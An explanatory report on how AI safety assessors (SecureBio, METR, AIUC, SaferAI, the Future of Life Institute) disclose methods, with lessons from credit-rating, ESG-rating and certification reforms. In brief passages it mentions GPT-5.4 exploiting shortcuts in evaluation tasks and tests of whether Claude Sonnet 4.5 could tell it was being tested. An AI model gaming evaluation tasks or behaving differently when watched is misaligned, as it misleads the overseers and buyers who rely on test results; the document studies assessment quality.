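### Secret tests with published reports

SecureBio withholds more of its test material than MLCommons does. It keeps some tasks to itself and regularly compares models' results on these with their results on its other tasks, since a gap could mean the other tasks have leaked. It also runs other private tests for developers without giving them the solutions or scoring information. Developers receive only overall statistics, so they can't work out which tasks their model failed and train it on those.

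Keeping the tasks private protects the test well, but if a reference solution is wrong, a developer whose model answered correctly would see only a slightly lower total score. Virologists outside SecureBio can't catch the mistake either unless SecureBio shows them the task.

SecureBio is more open about the conditions of its tests. In its reports, it lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and the versions of the model it could examine. It also discloses any funding and states whether limited access weakened its conclusions. With these details, a reader could argue, for example, that a test of a model with its safeguards on reveals little about what the model could do without them.

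SecureBio also publishes its own reports, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. It promises to publish errata when it finds an error or changes its mind. These are its stated policies, and outsiders can check only some of them. For instance, they can see whether an erratum appears, but not whether SecureBio found an error and said nothing.

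An assessor that doesn't publish its own report depends on the developer's account. A table comparing eight developers in a later edition of the Future of Life Institute's index shows how common this is. OpenAI has the final say over what its safety reports include about outside tests. Google DeepMind doesn't name its outside testers, and its own staff rate how severe the problems are and write the reports. Anthropic wrote its own summary of what UK AISI and Apollo Research found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both could publish separately after Anthropic reviewed their work.

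UK AISI shares its software more freely than its tests. It released Inspect, a program for running evaluations, as open source in 2024, and METR has since moved its own evaluations to Inspect, according to PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*. UK AISI has also published an engineering playbook for evaluators. Anyone can check Inspect for bugs and use it to rerun a public test. But UK AISI doesn't publish its most sensitive questions, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, and outsiders can't judge the quality of those questions from the software alone.

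### METR's open formula

METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes its formula, its analysis code and data from its runs. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. For any other success rate *p*, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives:

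time horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *β* is 1, the model's 80% time horizon is 2.5 hours. If *β* is 0.5, it is about 38 minutes. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest tasks. METR reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks adds even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the best models can already do nearly all of them.

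In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. Its software had included a penalty term when fitting a curve to the data, instead of finding the curve that best matched the data. METR explained the error and published the correct method, so other researchers can check the new figures against the data.

The public tasks let readers look for signs of contamination. Leaving them out usually has little effect on a model's 50% time horizon, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note. The drop comes from the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The model may have seen these tasks in training, or it may be unusually good at machine learning.

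Outsiders have used METR's openness to challenge its results from several directions:

- *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. Because the topics of the tasks are public, a developer could also train its model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.
- *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data on human performance to build another measure, the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as a human. This doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.
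- In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who had written tasks for METR removed those whose human completion times were only estimates. The forecast barely changed, and models were still on course to do month-long tasks before 2030.

The task writer also filtered the tasks by how private they were and got a forecast of mid-2039. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, METR replied that the filter had probably removed the easiest tasks and made the trend much noisier. It added that if privacy mattered this much, it would have to rethink its tasks and analysis. METR's explanation is plausible, and anyone with the data can test it. Outsiders couldn't settle a similar dispute about an AILuminate grade, because they don't have the individual marks.

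Most outsiders can't check METR's private tasks. If one of those tasks contains a shortcut like those GPT-5.4 exploited, the public data may show a model's use of it only as a success.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC publishes the requirements of AIUC-1 and a record of changes to them. Outside auditors, such as Schellman and BSI, check a company's policies and controls. AIUC tests the company's AI agent, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

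The published requirements contain a good deal of detail about what a company must do but little about how well its agent must perform. For instance, they require outsiders to test the agent for harmful answers, made-up information and unauthorised actions at least every three months, but they don't set a maximum failure rate for any of these tests.

Certified companies tend to advertise the number of tests. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and IT Brief New Zealand quotes an AIUC founder as saying that the software company UiPath went through more than 2,000. A buyer also needs to know how many tests the agents failed. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, certified companies receive a report that includes the evaluation results, so a buyer can ask them for it.

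As evidence that the gravest risks (cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear misuse) are being prevented, AIUC-1 mainly suggests test results from the developer of the underlying model. A reader of the certificate might assume that AIUC had checked these risks independently.

AIUC-1 also advises the companies it certifies to restrict access to records of adversarial tests, and to limit what they publish about their models' design, training data and performance. There are sensible security reasons for this, but a company that follows the advice closely will leave outsiders with less to check.

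In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser is concerned that the same organization, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The client chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Schellman says that AIUC helps clients fix any gaps before it runs the tests.

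AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but only for harms its policies cover. AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and it told the financial regulators that assessors should be transparent about their methods, findings and limitations. It also warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

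### Ratings with published reasons

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, show how much an assessor can publish when it has no test items to protect. They scored each of the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and published all 780 scores, each with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

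A developer can dispute a particular score by arguing that Stelling and colleagues misread the passage or missed a better one. Readers can also check the arithmetic. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best developer on every criterion would score 75% on governance, 54% on treating risks, 47% on identifying them and 28% on analysing them. The average is 51%, which matches the overall score they report, so the four parts apparently count equally. A reader who thinks governance should make up half the total can calculate that the overall score would rise to 59%.

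Scoring still requires expert judgement. Two careful people could disagree about how many points a phrase like "may consider" deserves, even after reading the same explanation. The criteria also come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a developer might object that they don't suit AI. Stelling and colleagues point out that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with thorough safety work but a vague document would therefore score badly.

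The AI Safety Index is broader but explains its grades less fully. It sorts 33 indicators into six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and publishes the evidence for each company. A panel of six named experts graded each company in each area and wrote justifications. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

A reader therefore can't tell whether the experts agreed. A C for risk assessment could come from six experts who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A and three who gave an F. Confidentiality may help experts grade frankly, especially if they work with the companies, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names. Readers also can't tell how an expert weighed the indicators within an area, for example whether a good bug bounty could make up for weak tests of dangerous capabilities.

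The final step is easier to check. Averaging Anthropic's six published letter grades gives 2.57 on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The index reports 2.64, so the areas seem to count about equally, and rounding probably explains the difference. The index appears to round down when it converts the overall score to a letter, since Anthropic's 2.64 is closer to a B− (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received. Rounding to the nearest grade would also raise xAI from D to D+, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek from F to D−. The Future of Life Institute presents the two Chinese companies' failing grades as one of its main findings, but those grades depend partly on how the index rounds.

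### How to score a company that says nothing

Company ratings rely mostly on what companies disclose, so raters have to decide how to score what companies don't disclose. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Google has protected valuable systems from hackers for decades, so the mark probably overstated the risk that someone would steal its models. But if AI Lab Watch had assumed that Google's security was good, Google would have had less reason to publish anything.

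Giving silent companies a generous score rewards those with something to hide. Suppose four companies deserve security scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and the rater gives any silent company the average, 60. The two worst companies then stay silent. Their true average is 40, so the rater lowers the score for silence to 40, and the company that deserves 50 now does better by disclosing. Only the worst company stays silent, and the rater can safely give it 30. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described this process in 1981.

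The argument depends on the assumption that companies can disclose the truth with little effort or risk and that others can verify it. This assumption doesn't fit security well, because a detailed description of a company's defences might help an attacker. A company that deserves a 90 may have a good reason to stay silent, so the rater can't assume that a silent company is a bad one. The assumption is more reasonable for something like a whistleblowing policy, which a company can publish with almost no effort or risk.

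The Future of Life Institute's table of outside testing has the same problem. Its entry for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud is only "Not Mentioned", which could mean that nobody outside those companies tested their models or that the companies didn't report the testing. The difference should matter to a buyer assessing the models' risks, though a campaigner for transparency may object to both.

The institute also sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Answering it is one of the 33 indicators, so a company can raise its grade both by responding and through the information it provides. The institute acknowledges that it grades companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The two Chinese companies' low grades are therefore better evidence that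 they disclose little than that their models are dangerous.

A rater could avoid the dilemma by publishing a score for disclosure and a separate range for risk. Suppose security makes up 20% of the total, and a company that says nothing about security averages 60 on everything else. Its total could be from 48 to 68, depending on its real security. If the rater scored silence as zero, the company would get 48 and rank below a rival whose score of 55 is well documented. The range shows that the rater doesn't know which company is safer. The separate disclosure score would still give the company a reason to disclose more.

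### How far assessors agree

Anthropic came first in both company ratings. Their agreement is weaker evidence because SaferAI also analysed the companies' safety frameworks for the AI Safety Index, so the two ratings share a source and probably some judgements. But Anthropic's lead in the index doesn't depend on SaferAI, since excluding the safety frameworks grade and averaging the other five leaves all seven companies in the same order.

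Both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, so both would rank Anthropic too high if it merely documented its work better than its rivals did.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the same kind of estimates as METR's website, but takes them directly from METR's analysis. Agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, because a mistake by METR would appear in both.

Agreement among the assessors that test models is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute lists nine groups that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, and five of them looked at biological risks. SecureBio, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested what the model could do, while FAR.AI and the testing platform Gray Swan tried to get past its safeguards. Even if all five had published a number, the numbers would measure different things. UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs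 of misalignment, such as whether it could tell that someone was testing it, but they used different methods, and most readers had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the results.

Public benchmarks provide better evidence because researchers can run several of them on the same models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud but much less similarly on privacy or hate speech. Nobody can yet compare AILuminate this way with the private tests of SecureBio or UK AISI. UK AISI hopes that the International Network's shared guidance will make evaluations easier to compare. The assessors could also each score the same ten models and publish only their rankings, without revealing any of their questions.

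## What disclosure changed in credit and ESG ratings

AI safety assessment is too new to show how a rating industry behaves once its methods are public. Credit ratings, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, have a much longer record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had free copies of the software behind some of the most important ratings. After the crisis, governments made the rating agencies disclose much more. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct are newer, and ESG raters disagree with each other far more often than credit rating agencies do.

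### How agencies make credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades bonds on a scale from AAA, the safest, to D, for a bond in default. Analysts study the borrower, and a committee decides the grade. S&P and Fitch grades reflect the probability of default, while Moody's grades reflect the expected loss.

The borrower usually pays for a credit rating, which gives the agency the same motive for leniency as an assessor paid by an AI developer. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) point out that other payers can have conflicts of interest too. An investor about to buy a bond may prefer a low rating, because the bond will then pay more interest. An insurer may want a high one, because it can then hold less capital against the bond.

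Governments made ratings matter more by writing them into rules. Carrier Management (2013) traces the practice to a 1936 US rule on which bonds banks could hold. By June 2008, at least 44 SEC rules and forms referred to ratings, according to *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). The paper also cites a survey of 200 pension sponsors and investment managers in the US and Europe, 75% of whom set a minimum rating for the bonds they bought. Only five non-financial companies had a AAA rating in 2007, so ordinary borrowers couldn't supply nearly enough AAA debt, and banks made more by pooling riskier loans.

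### Products built to the model

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that pays several classes of investors in a fixed order. The lowest class takes the first losses, and the top class loses money only after the others have lost everything. Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million CDO from 2003, held mostly speculative loans with an average rating of BB−. It still raised 79% of its money from AAA notes, because the investors who provided the other 21% would absorb losses first.

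This is sound in principle, but the right grade for the top class depends heavily on the correlation between defaults, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top class loses money only if both default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.7% if their correlation is 0.3.

Benmelech and Dlugosz describe how S&P rated CDOs made of company loans, known as collateralised loan obligations (CLOs):

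1. S&P gave each loan a probability of default, based on its type, rating and maturity.
2. It made assumptions about how far the loans would default together, then simulated the pool many times.
3. It worked out how many defaults each class had to survive. For a AAA rating on a pool with a seven-year maturity, this was the level that the simulated defaults had no more than a 0.14% chance of exceeding. The typical AAA class had to survive the default of 41% of the pool.
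4. The bank ran its own simulation of the pool's cash flows to show that the class would still get its money at that level.

S&P gave the software for the first three steps to the banks that designed the products. One of its outputs, "excess collateral", was the largest share of the pool a bank could remove and still earn a given rating. A bank could therefore find the cheapest design that would get a AAA before it applied for the rating.

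Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 3,912 classes of notes from 531 CLOs. About 85% of the pools had an average rating of B, but about 71% of the money raised came from AAA notes. The CLOs were also very similar: nearly two-thirds used one of four structures, and in the middle half of the sample, AAA notes made up between 68% and 75% of the total. They speculate that banks were using a standard design aimed at the rating model. But they also suggest that investors liked uniform products because these were quicker to check, so the uniformity is only indirect evidence that banks designed to the model. The "excess collateral" figure is better evidence, because a bank that wanted to design to the rating had an obvious use for it.

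A bank could also exploit whatever the model left out. The model gave two loans of the same type, rating and maturity the same probability of default, even if one was riskier. The riskier loan would usually pay more interest, so a bank that knew the model had a reason to choose it.

The harm this did probably depended on how wrong the model was. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that by July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 30% of the AAA ratings on CLOs, but 78.6% of those on CDOs made of asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage debt. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) argues that the agencies relied too much on models that ignored how a weak economy can raise defaults everywhere at once. Because so many products had the same design, one mistake in a model affected all of them. Moody's downgraded more than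 36,000 classes of pooled debt in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of these had been AAA.

### Adjustments made outside the model

Griffin and Tang asked whether one of the three big rating agencies, which Griffin's later work identifies as S&P, had followed its own model. They obtained data from the agency on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including its assumptions, the model's output and the final ratings for each.

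The agency's model was largely predictable. Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation from standard textbook methods and average figures for each pool, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. But the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the model had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

Griffin and Tang call the difference between the two shares an "adjustment", since the industry had no name for it. The agency adjusted upwards in 84% of cases. On average it added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share, or about $60 million for a $500 million CDO. The adjustments were largest for CDOs with the lowest AAA share under the model. In the lowest fifth, the average share rose from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, 85.3% of the debt was rated AAA and the adjustment was about zero.

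The agency had said openly that a committee decided its ratings and also considered the manager's quality, the legal documents and any insurance, which could have justified the adjustments. Griffin and Tang found that the managers' experience, insurance, emergency credit lines and spare collateral did not explain them. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more often later. If the committee had been rewarding real strengths, those CDOs should have done at least as well as the others.

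The agency also departed from its published standard for AAA. Of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's AAA limit on the probability of default, and over 90% met only the limit for AA. From about April 1 that year, most new CDOs complied exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the AAA notes would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

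Credit ratings therefore failed in two ways. Banks could game a model they knew, and the agency could override the model without telling anyone. Keeping the model secret would have made gaming harder but wouldn't have prevented the overrides. Publishing the model wouldn't have revealed the overrides, which Griffin and Tang could measure only because they had both the model's output and the final rating.

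An AI assessor can deal with each problem separately. S&P's free software was roughly like giving a developer an exact copy of the grader. MLCommons avoids this by keeping its grader secret. An assessor can also show whether it has overridden its own rule, without revealing any test items, by publishing the score the rule produced, the score it announced and the reason for any difference.

### Choosing the most lenient agency

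A bank that didn't like one agency's rating could try another. This practice, called rating shopping, raises published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies rate the same bond and their errors are independent and equally large, the highest rating will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too high. A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes the best score gets the same kind of advantage. Investors could have allowed for the effect if they had known which agencies the bank approached, but before the reforms a bank could pay a small fee to drop an agency and keep that agency's opinion private.

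An agency may also relax its standards to keep the bank's business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls this "catering" and tries to distinguish it from shopping. If agencies keep to their standards and banks shop, products that meet two agencies' standards should be safer than products that meet only one agency's.

The evidence on rating shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) found that pooled debt with a single rating was more likely to be downgraded, which is consistent with issuers shopping for ratings. They add that more than 80% of the classes had two or three ratings, so shopping can't explain most of the collapse. Griffin and colleagues found the opposite among 2,790 CDOs, where AAA notes rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than notes rated by only one. They suggest caution about the earlier result because its data end in January 2008,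 before many of the downgrades. The two papers also cover different kinds of debt.

Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates differed by 30.3% on average for the probability of default and by 57.2% for correlation. Under a common model, these differences should have changed the AAA share by 10.5%. But in the wider sample, among products that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave a AAA to 96.3% by value.

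Adjustments seem to have narrowed the gap between the two agencies' AAA figures. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P tended to add about 7% to its own figure. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's added about 3.5%. The agencies later downgraded the products they had adjusted most, and each was harsher on products whose loans it had originally judged riskier than its rival did.

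These statistical patterns can't show what the analysts were thinking, but they fit what Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the relevant team at Moody's, told the US government's inquiry into the crisis. He said he had managed to refuse only one CDO, and that the bank got the two AAA ratings it wanted by going to another agency.

Investors accepted lower interest on notes with two AAA ratings, apparently because they took the second rating as confirmation of the first. It was poor confirmation if each agency took the other's ratings into account. Matching AI safety scores could also be poor confirmation if a developer chooses its assessors and can drop the strict ones. A reader would learn more from matching scores if a third party had picked the assessors, or if each assessor had committed to its score before seeing the other's.

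### What the law now makes agencies disclose

The US passed laws on rating agencies in 2006 and 2010 and added detailed rules in 2014. The SEC staff report sets out the requirements for agencies registered with the SEC, of which there were ten at the end of 2024.

| What the agency records or discloses | Who can see it | What it helps them check |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of its methods | The public | Whether the approach is sensible |
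| Rating histories and performance statistics | The public | Whether low-rated debt defaulted more often |
| Significant errors in its methods | The public | Which ratings may be wrong |
| The method version, types of data and sensitivity to assumptions behind each rating | Anyone who can see the rating | How easily the rating could change |
| Its reasons for departing materially from a model when it rates pooled debt | The SEC, on request | Whether it had good grounds for an override |

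The last of these rules addresses the problem that Griffin and Tang found, but the explanation goes to the regulator, not to investors. Griffin and colleagues recommended going further and having agencies report all their key assumptions, the underlying data, their fees and every discretionary choice.

Similar EU rules on credit ratings date from 2009. Agencies must publish their methods, models and main assumptions, and test the methods against past results. An agency that finds an error in a method must correct it and tell the regulator and the borrowers affected. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, also keeps a public database of how ratings have performed.

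Neither regulator judges the quality of a rating method. US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so its inspectors check whether an agency followed its own procedures. SEC staff say that an agency's registration is not a "seal of approval".

The US also tried to create competition. Since 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate pooled debt has had to post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use the material to publish unsolicited ratings. The SEC hoped these would expose inflated ratings and help the hired agency resist pressure from the bank.

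### Whether the reforms worked

The data-sharing rule seems to have failed. Three finance trade groups, CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, say in their *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) that they know of no unsolicited rating in the 15 years since the rule took effect. They say banks now avoid phone calls with rating agencies because they would have to write up and post whatever they said. The groups want to end the posting requirement, which costs their members money, so they have an interest in calling it useless. But unsolicited ratings are meant to be public, so one would be easy to find if it existed.

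A likely reason is that nobody pays a rival agency for such a rating. It would have to do the full analysis for free, and it might annoy a bank it hoped to work for. An agency that opens ten or more of these files in a year also has to promise to rate at least 10% of them. AI assessors would face the same problem if a law gave them access to a developer's model but no money to test it.

In 2013, SEC inspections found that one large agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own methods, and that all the large agencies had kept inadequate records of their rating decisions, according to Carrier Management. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that the SEC was still finding agencies that broke their own criteria. In September 2024, the SEC settled cases against six agencies, including the three largest, for failing to keep staff messages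 about ratings.

These findings are partly encouraging, because an inspector can catch an agency breaking its rules only if the rules are written down. But the same faults kept recurring, and the 2013 report didn't name the agencies, so investors couldn't tell whose ratings to doubt.

Rating shopping is still a worry, especially where there is less disclosure. Agencies now issue many private ratings, which they show only to the borrower or chosen investors, along with the required explanation. Insurers use private ratings to work out how much capital they need, and small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. US insurance regulators have noticed growing gaps between agencies' ratings of the same debt. SEC staff think the pressure to be lenient is stronger for private ratings because outsiders can't examine them. If they are right, public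 disclosure restrains agencies somewhat, though the staff give no measurement of the difference.

Governments also tried to make ratings matter less. The 2010 law required US regulators to stop relying on them. But insurers' capital requirements, which state regulators oversee, still depend on ratings, and many investment funds' own guidelines require ratings from particular agencies.

### Why ESG raters disagree

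ESG ratings resemble ratings of AI companies more than credit ratings do, because ESG raters must decide what good conduct is before they can measure it. An early version of one study compared five ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their scores, according to MIT Sloan. At that correlation, one rater's scores account for only about 37% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from different agencies agree much more closely.

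Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, the published version of the study, covers six raters and asks where the disagreement comes from. It sorts the raters' indicators into a common set of categories and separates three sources:

- **Scope:** one rater counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement:** both raters cover a topic but assess it differently. For instance, one judges working conditions by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits.
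- **Weights:** the raters disagree about how much each topic should count.

A hypothetical company shows how these differences combine. The first rater gives it 80 for emissions and 40 for working conditions, for an average of 60. The second rater also gives it 80 for emissions but 70 for working conditions, which would raise the average to 75. It also scores lobbying, at 20, which lowers the equally weighted average to 56.7. It then weights emissions at 50%, working conditions at 30% and lobbying at 20%, for a final score of 65. The two totals differ by only five points, although the raters agree on little besides emissions.

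Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the real disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. On these figures, nearly all of the disagreement would remain if every rater used the same weights. Weights can still determine an individual result, as in the earlier example where changing them made one model fail. But when two raters disagree, the first question should usually be what they measured and how. Similarly, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the grader moved AI safety scores more than changing the questions did.

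"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company in particular categories. In the AI Safety Index, for example, an expert's good opinion of a company's research could raise the grade that expert gives its governance, and readers couldn't see this because the individual grades are confidential.

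Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose having regulators impose one rating method because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, which companies could then manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. They also find that the scores contain useful information despite the disagreement among raters, especially about stock returns. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2025), Berg supports standard rules for what companies disclose but is wary of regulating how raters interpret those disclosures. AI regulators could similarly require every developer to report the same facts about its testing and let assessors disagree about what the facts mean.

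### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The EU's ESG ratings regulation, which has applied since July 2, 2026, covers disclosure and conflicts of interest but does not prescribe a rating method. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* explains that ESMA supervises the raters directly. Raters must publish a description of their methods, and those that combine environmental, social and governance factors into one score must also disclose the weight of each.

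A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that the EU published two supplementary regulations on July 28. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public and what they must disclose to their customers and the companies they rate. The other sets out how they must separate rating from their other business. Both apply retroactively from July 2, according to Linklaters.

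Existing raters, except small ones, had until August 2 to tell ESMA they wanted to continue and until November 2 to apply for authorisation, according to a separate Linklaters note. It is too early to know whether the rules have improved the ratings. Berg and colleagues' results suggest that the published weights will explain little of the disagreement between raters, and that descriptions of what each rater measures should be more useful. Even perfect disclosure wouldn't make the raters agree, but their disagreement isn't necessarily a problem if customers can choose the rater whose priorities match theirs.

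### Defaults are common and catastrophes are not

Credit ratings are easier to check than ESG ratings or AI safety scores, because each grade corresponds to a default rate and borrowers default often enough for outsiders to verify it. Benmelech and Dlugosz give these seven-year default rates for corporate bonds. The S&P figures are the ones S&P's CDO software used.

| Grade | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
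| AAA | 0.14% | 0.31% |
| AA | 0.40% | 0.55% |
| A | 0.96% | 0.78% |
| BBB | 4.6% | 2.86% |
| BB | 14.1% | 15.32% |
| B | 32.2% | 35.55% |

An investor checking whether Moody's can tell BBB from BB would need about 80 bonds of each grade to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in default rates at the 5% significance level. Telling AAA from AA would take about 12,000 of each. Both figures assume that defaults are independent and that the true rates are those in the table. Even in credit, then, outcomes test the lower grades well but the highest grades only weakly.

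ESG ratings have no equivalent, because no single event proves a rater wrong. For this reason, Berg expects raters to keep disagreeing. An AI company's overall safety grade has the same weakness if it doesn't predict how often anything will go wrong.

An AI assessor could predict catastrophes, but nobody could check the predictions in time. Suppose a model with a good grade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a bad grade has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Detecting that difference with the same confidence would take about 11,000 models in each group, and the badly graded group would cause about 11 catastrophes.

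A clean record can also be misleading. AAA notes from CDOs were at first as stable as AAA corporate bonds. Mass downgrades began in August 2007, and two years later only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample remained. The early record gave little indication of the main danger, that many loans would fail together. AI products may carry a similar risk if many run on the same few models, because one undiscovered flaw could affect them all at once.

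The credit record is a better guide to frequent AI failures, like unsafe answers or successful jailbreaks. An assessor could state what each grade predicts, such as no more than five unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations, and publish its past predictions beside the actual results. Developers would have to supply those results, and someone would have to check that they counted honestly.

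## How certification bodies combine public criteria with confidential files

Certification, which covers products from toys to medical implants, divides assessment among separate organisations. A standards body publishes the criteria, a certifier checks its clients against them and keeps the files confidential, and an accreditor checks the certifier. Customers can read the criteria but not the files, and the accreditor can see how the certifier applied the criteria. A credit rating agency, by contrast, writes its own method, applies it and keeps most of its working papers confidential.

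An AI assessor could keep its test items secret under a similar arrangement. The arrangement's usefulness depends on whether anyone rechecks the product or only the paperwork.

### Who checks whom

| Organisation | Job | Example | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Writes the criteria | ISO | The criteria, usually for a fee |
| Certifier | Checks clients against the criteria | BSI | Who holds a certificate and what it covers |
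| Accreditor | Checks that certifiers are competent and impartial | UKAS in the UK | Which certifiers it has accredited, and for what |
| Forum of accreditors | Has accreditors evaluate each other | International Accreditation Forum | Which accreditors it recognises |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for certifiers as well as for their clients. *Conformity assessment* (2015), known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to certifiers of management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. *Conformity assessment* (2012), known as ISO/IEC 17065, applies to certifiers of products, processes and services. In AI, a management system certificate would apply to the developer, and a product certificate would apply to the model.

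ISO/IEC 17065 sets no requirements for developing certification criteria. An accreditor can therefore confirm that a certifier applies its criteria competently and fairly without evaluating whether the criteria are sound. In principle, an accreditor could approve a certifier that passed any chatbot scoring above 50 on the harmful-request test.

Some product certifiers keep testing samples from the factory and shops for as long as the certificate lasts, while others test only one example of the product. An AI certifier would likewise have to choose between repeatedly testing the version customers use and testing one version before release.

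### Rules for certifiers

The client usually pays the certifier. ISO acknowledges that this may threaten impartiality, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't forbid it. The standard requires a certifier to identify its conflicts of interest, show how it reduces them, and turn down work if a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, for example if its own subsidiary asks for a certificate. It also warns certifiers about trusting a familiar client instead of looking for evidence, and about clients who threaten to replace them.

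ISO/IEC 17065 is more specific. USDA (2019), the US agriculture department, reproduces its main rules in a checklist for certifiers:

- A certifier may not sell consultancy to its clients, or suggest that certification would be easier if they hired a particular consultant.
- Staff who advised a client on a product may not decide whether to certify it until a set period has passed, often two years.
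- A committee or similar body, in which no single interest dominates, must monitor the certifier's impartiality. It can see all the information it needs, and can go to the authorities or the accreditor if managers ignore it.

AIUC certifies AI agents and helps clients fix gaps before it tests the agents. Under these rules, a certifier may explain its findings and clarify its requirements, so whether AIUC's help would be allowed depends on how specific it is.

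A certifier must keep almost everything it learns about a client confidential. But on request, it must describe its evaluation procedures, its rules for granting and withdrawing certificates, its funding sources and its complaints process. An AI assessor could probably meet this disclosure requirement by explaining how it tests models, without releasing the test items.

A client that disagrees with a decision can appeal, and anyone else can complain. Under both standards, the people who decide the outcome must not have worked on the original certification. A customer who suspects that a certified product is unsafe can prompt an investigation, but the file is normally confidential, so the customer can't read it to find out what the certifier missed.

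### Watching an audit

Accreditors review a sample of each certifier's files and also watch some of its audits. The International Accreditation Forum's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets out how they should do the watching, which it calls witnessing:

1. The certifier supplies its schedule of audits, and the accreditor chooses which to attend. It may choose complex clients, for instance, or clients that have attracted complaints.
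2. Before the visit, the accreditor receives the audit plan, any relevant earlier reports and evidence that the auditors are competent.
3. Its staff normally watch the whole on-site audit. They can ask for any document the auditors review, but they may not question the client or give opinions during the audit. If they notice an imminent and serious danger, they tell the lead auditor in private.
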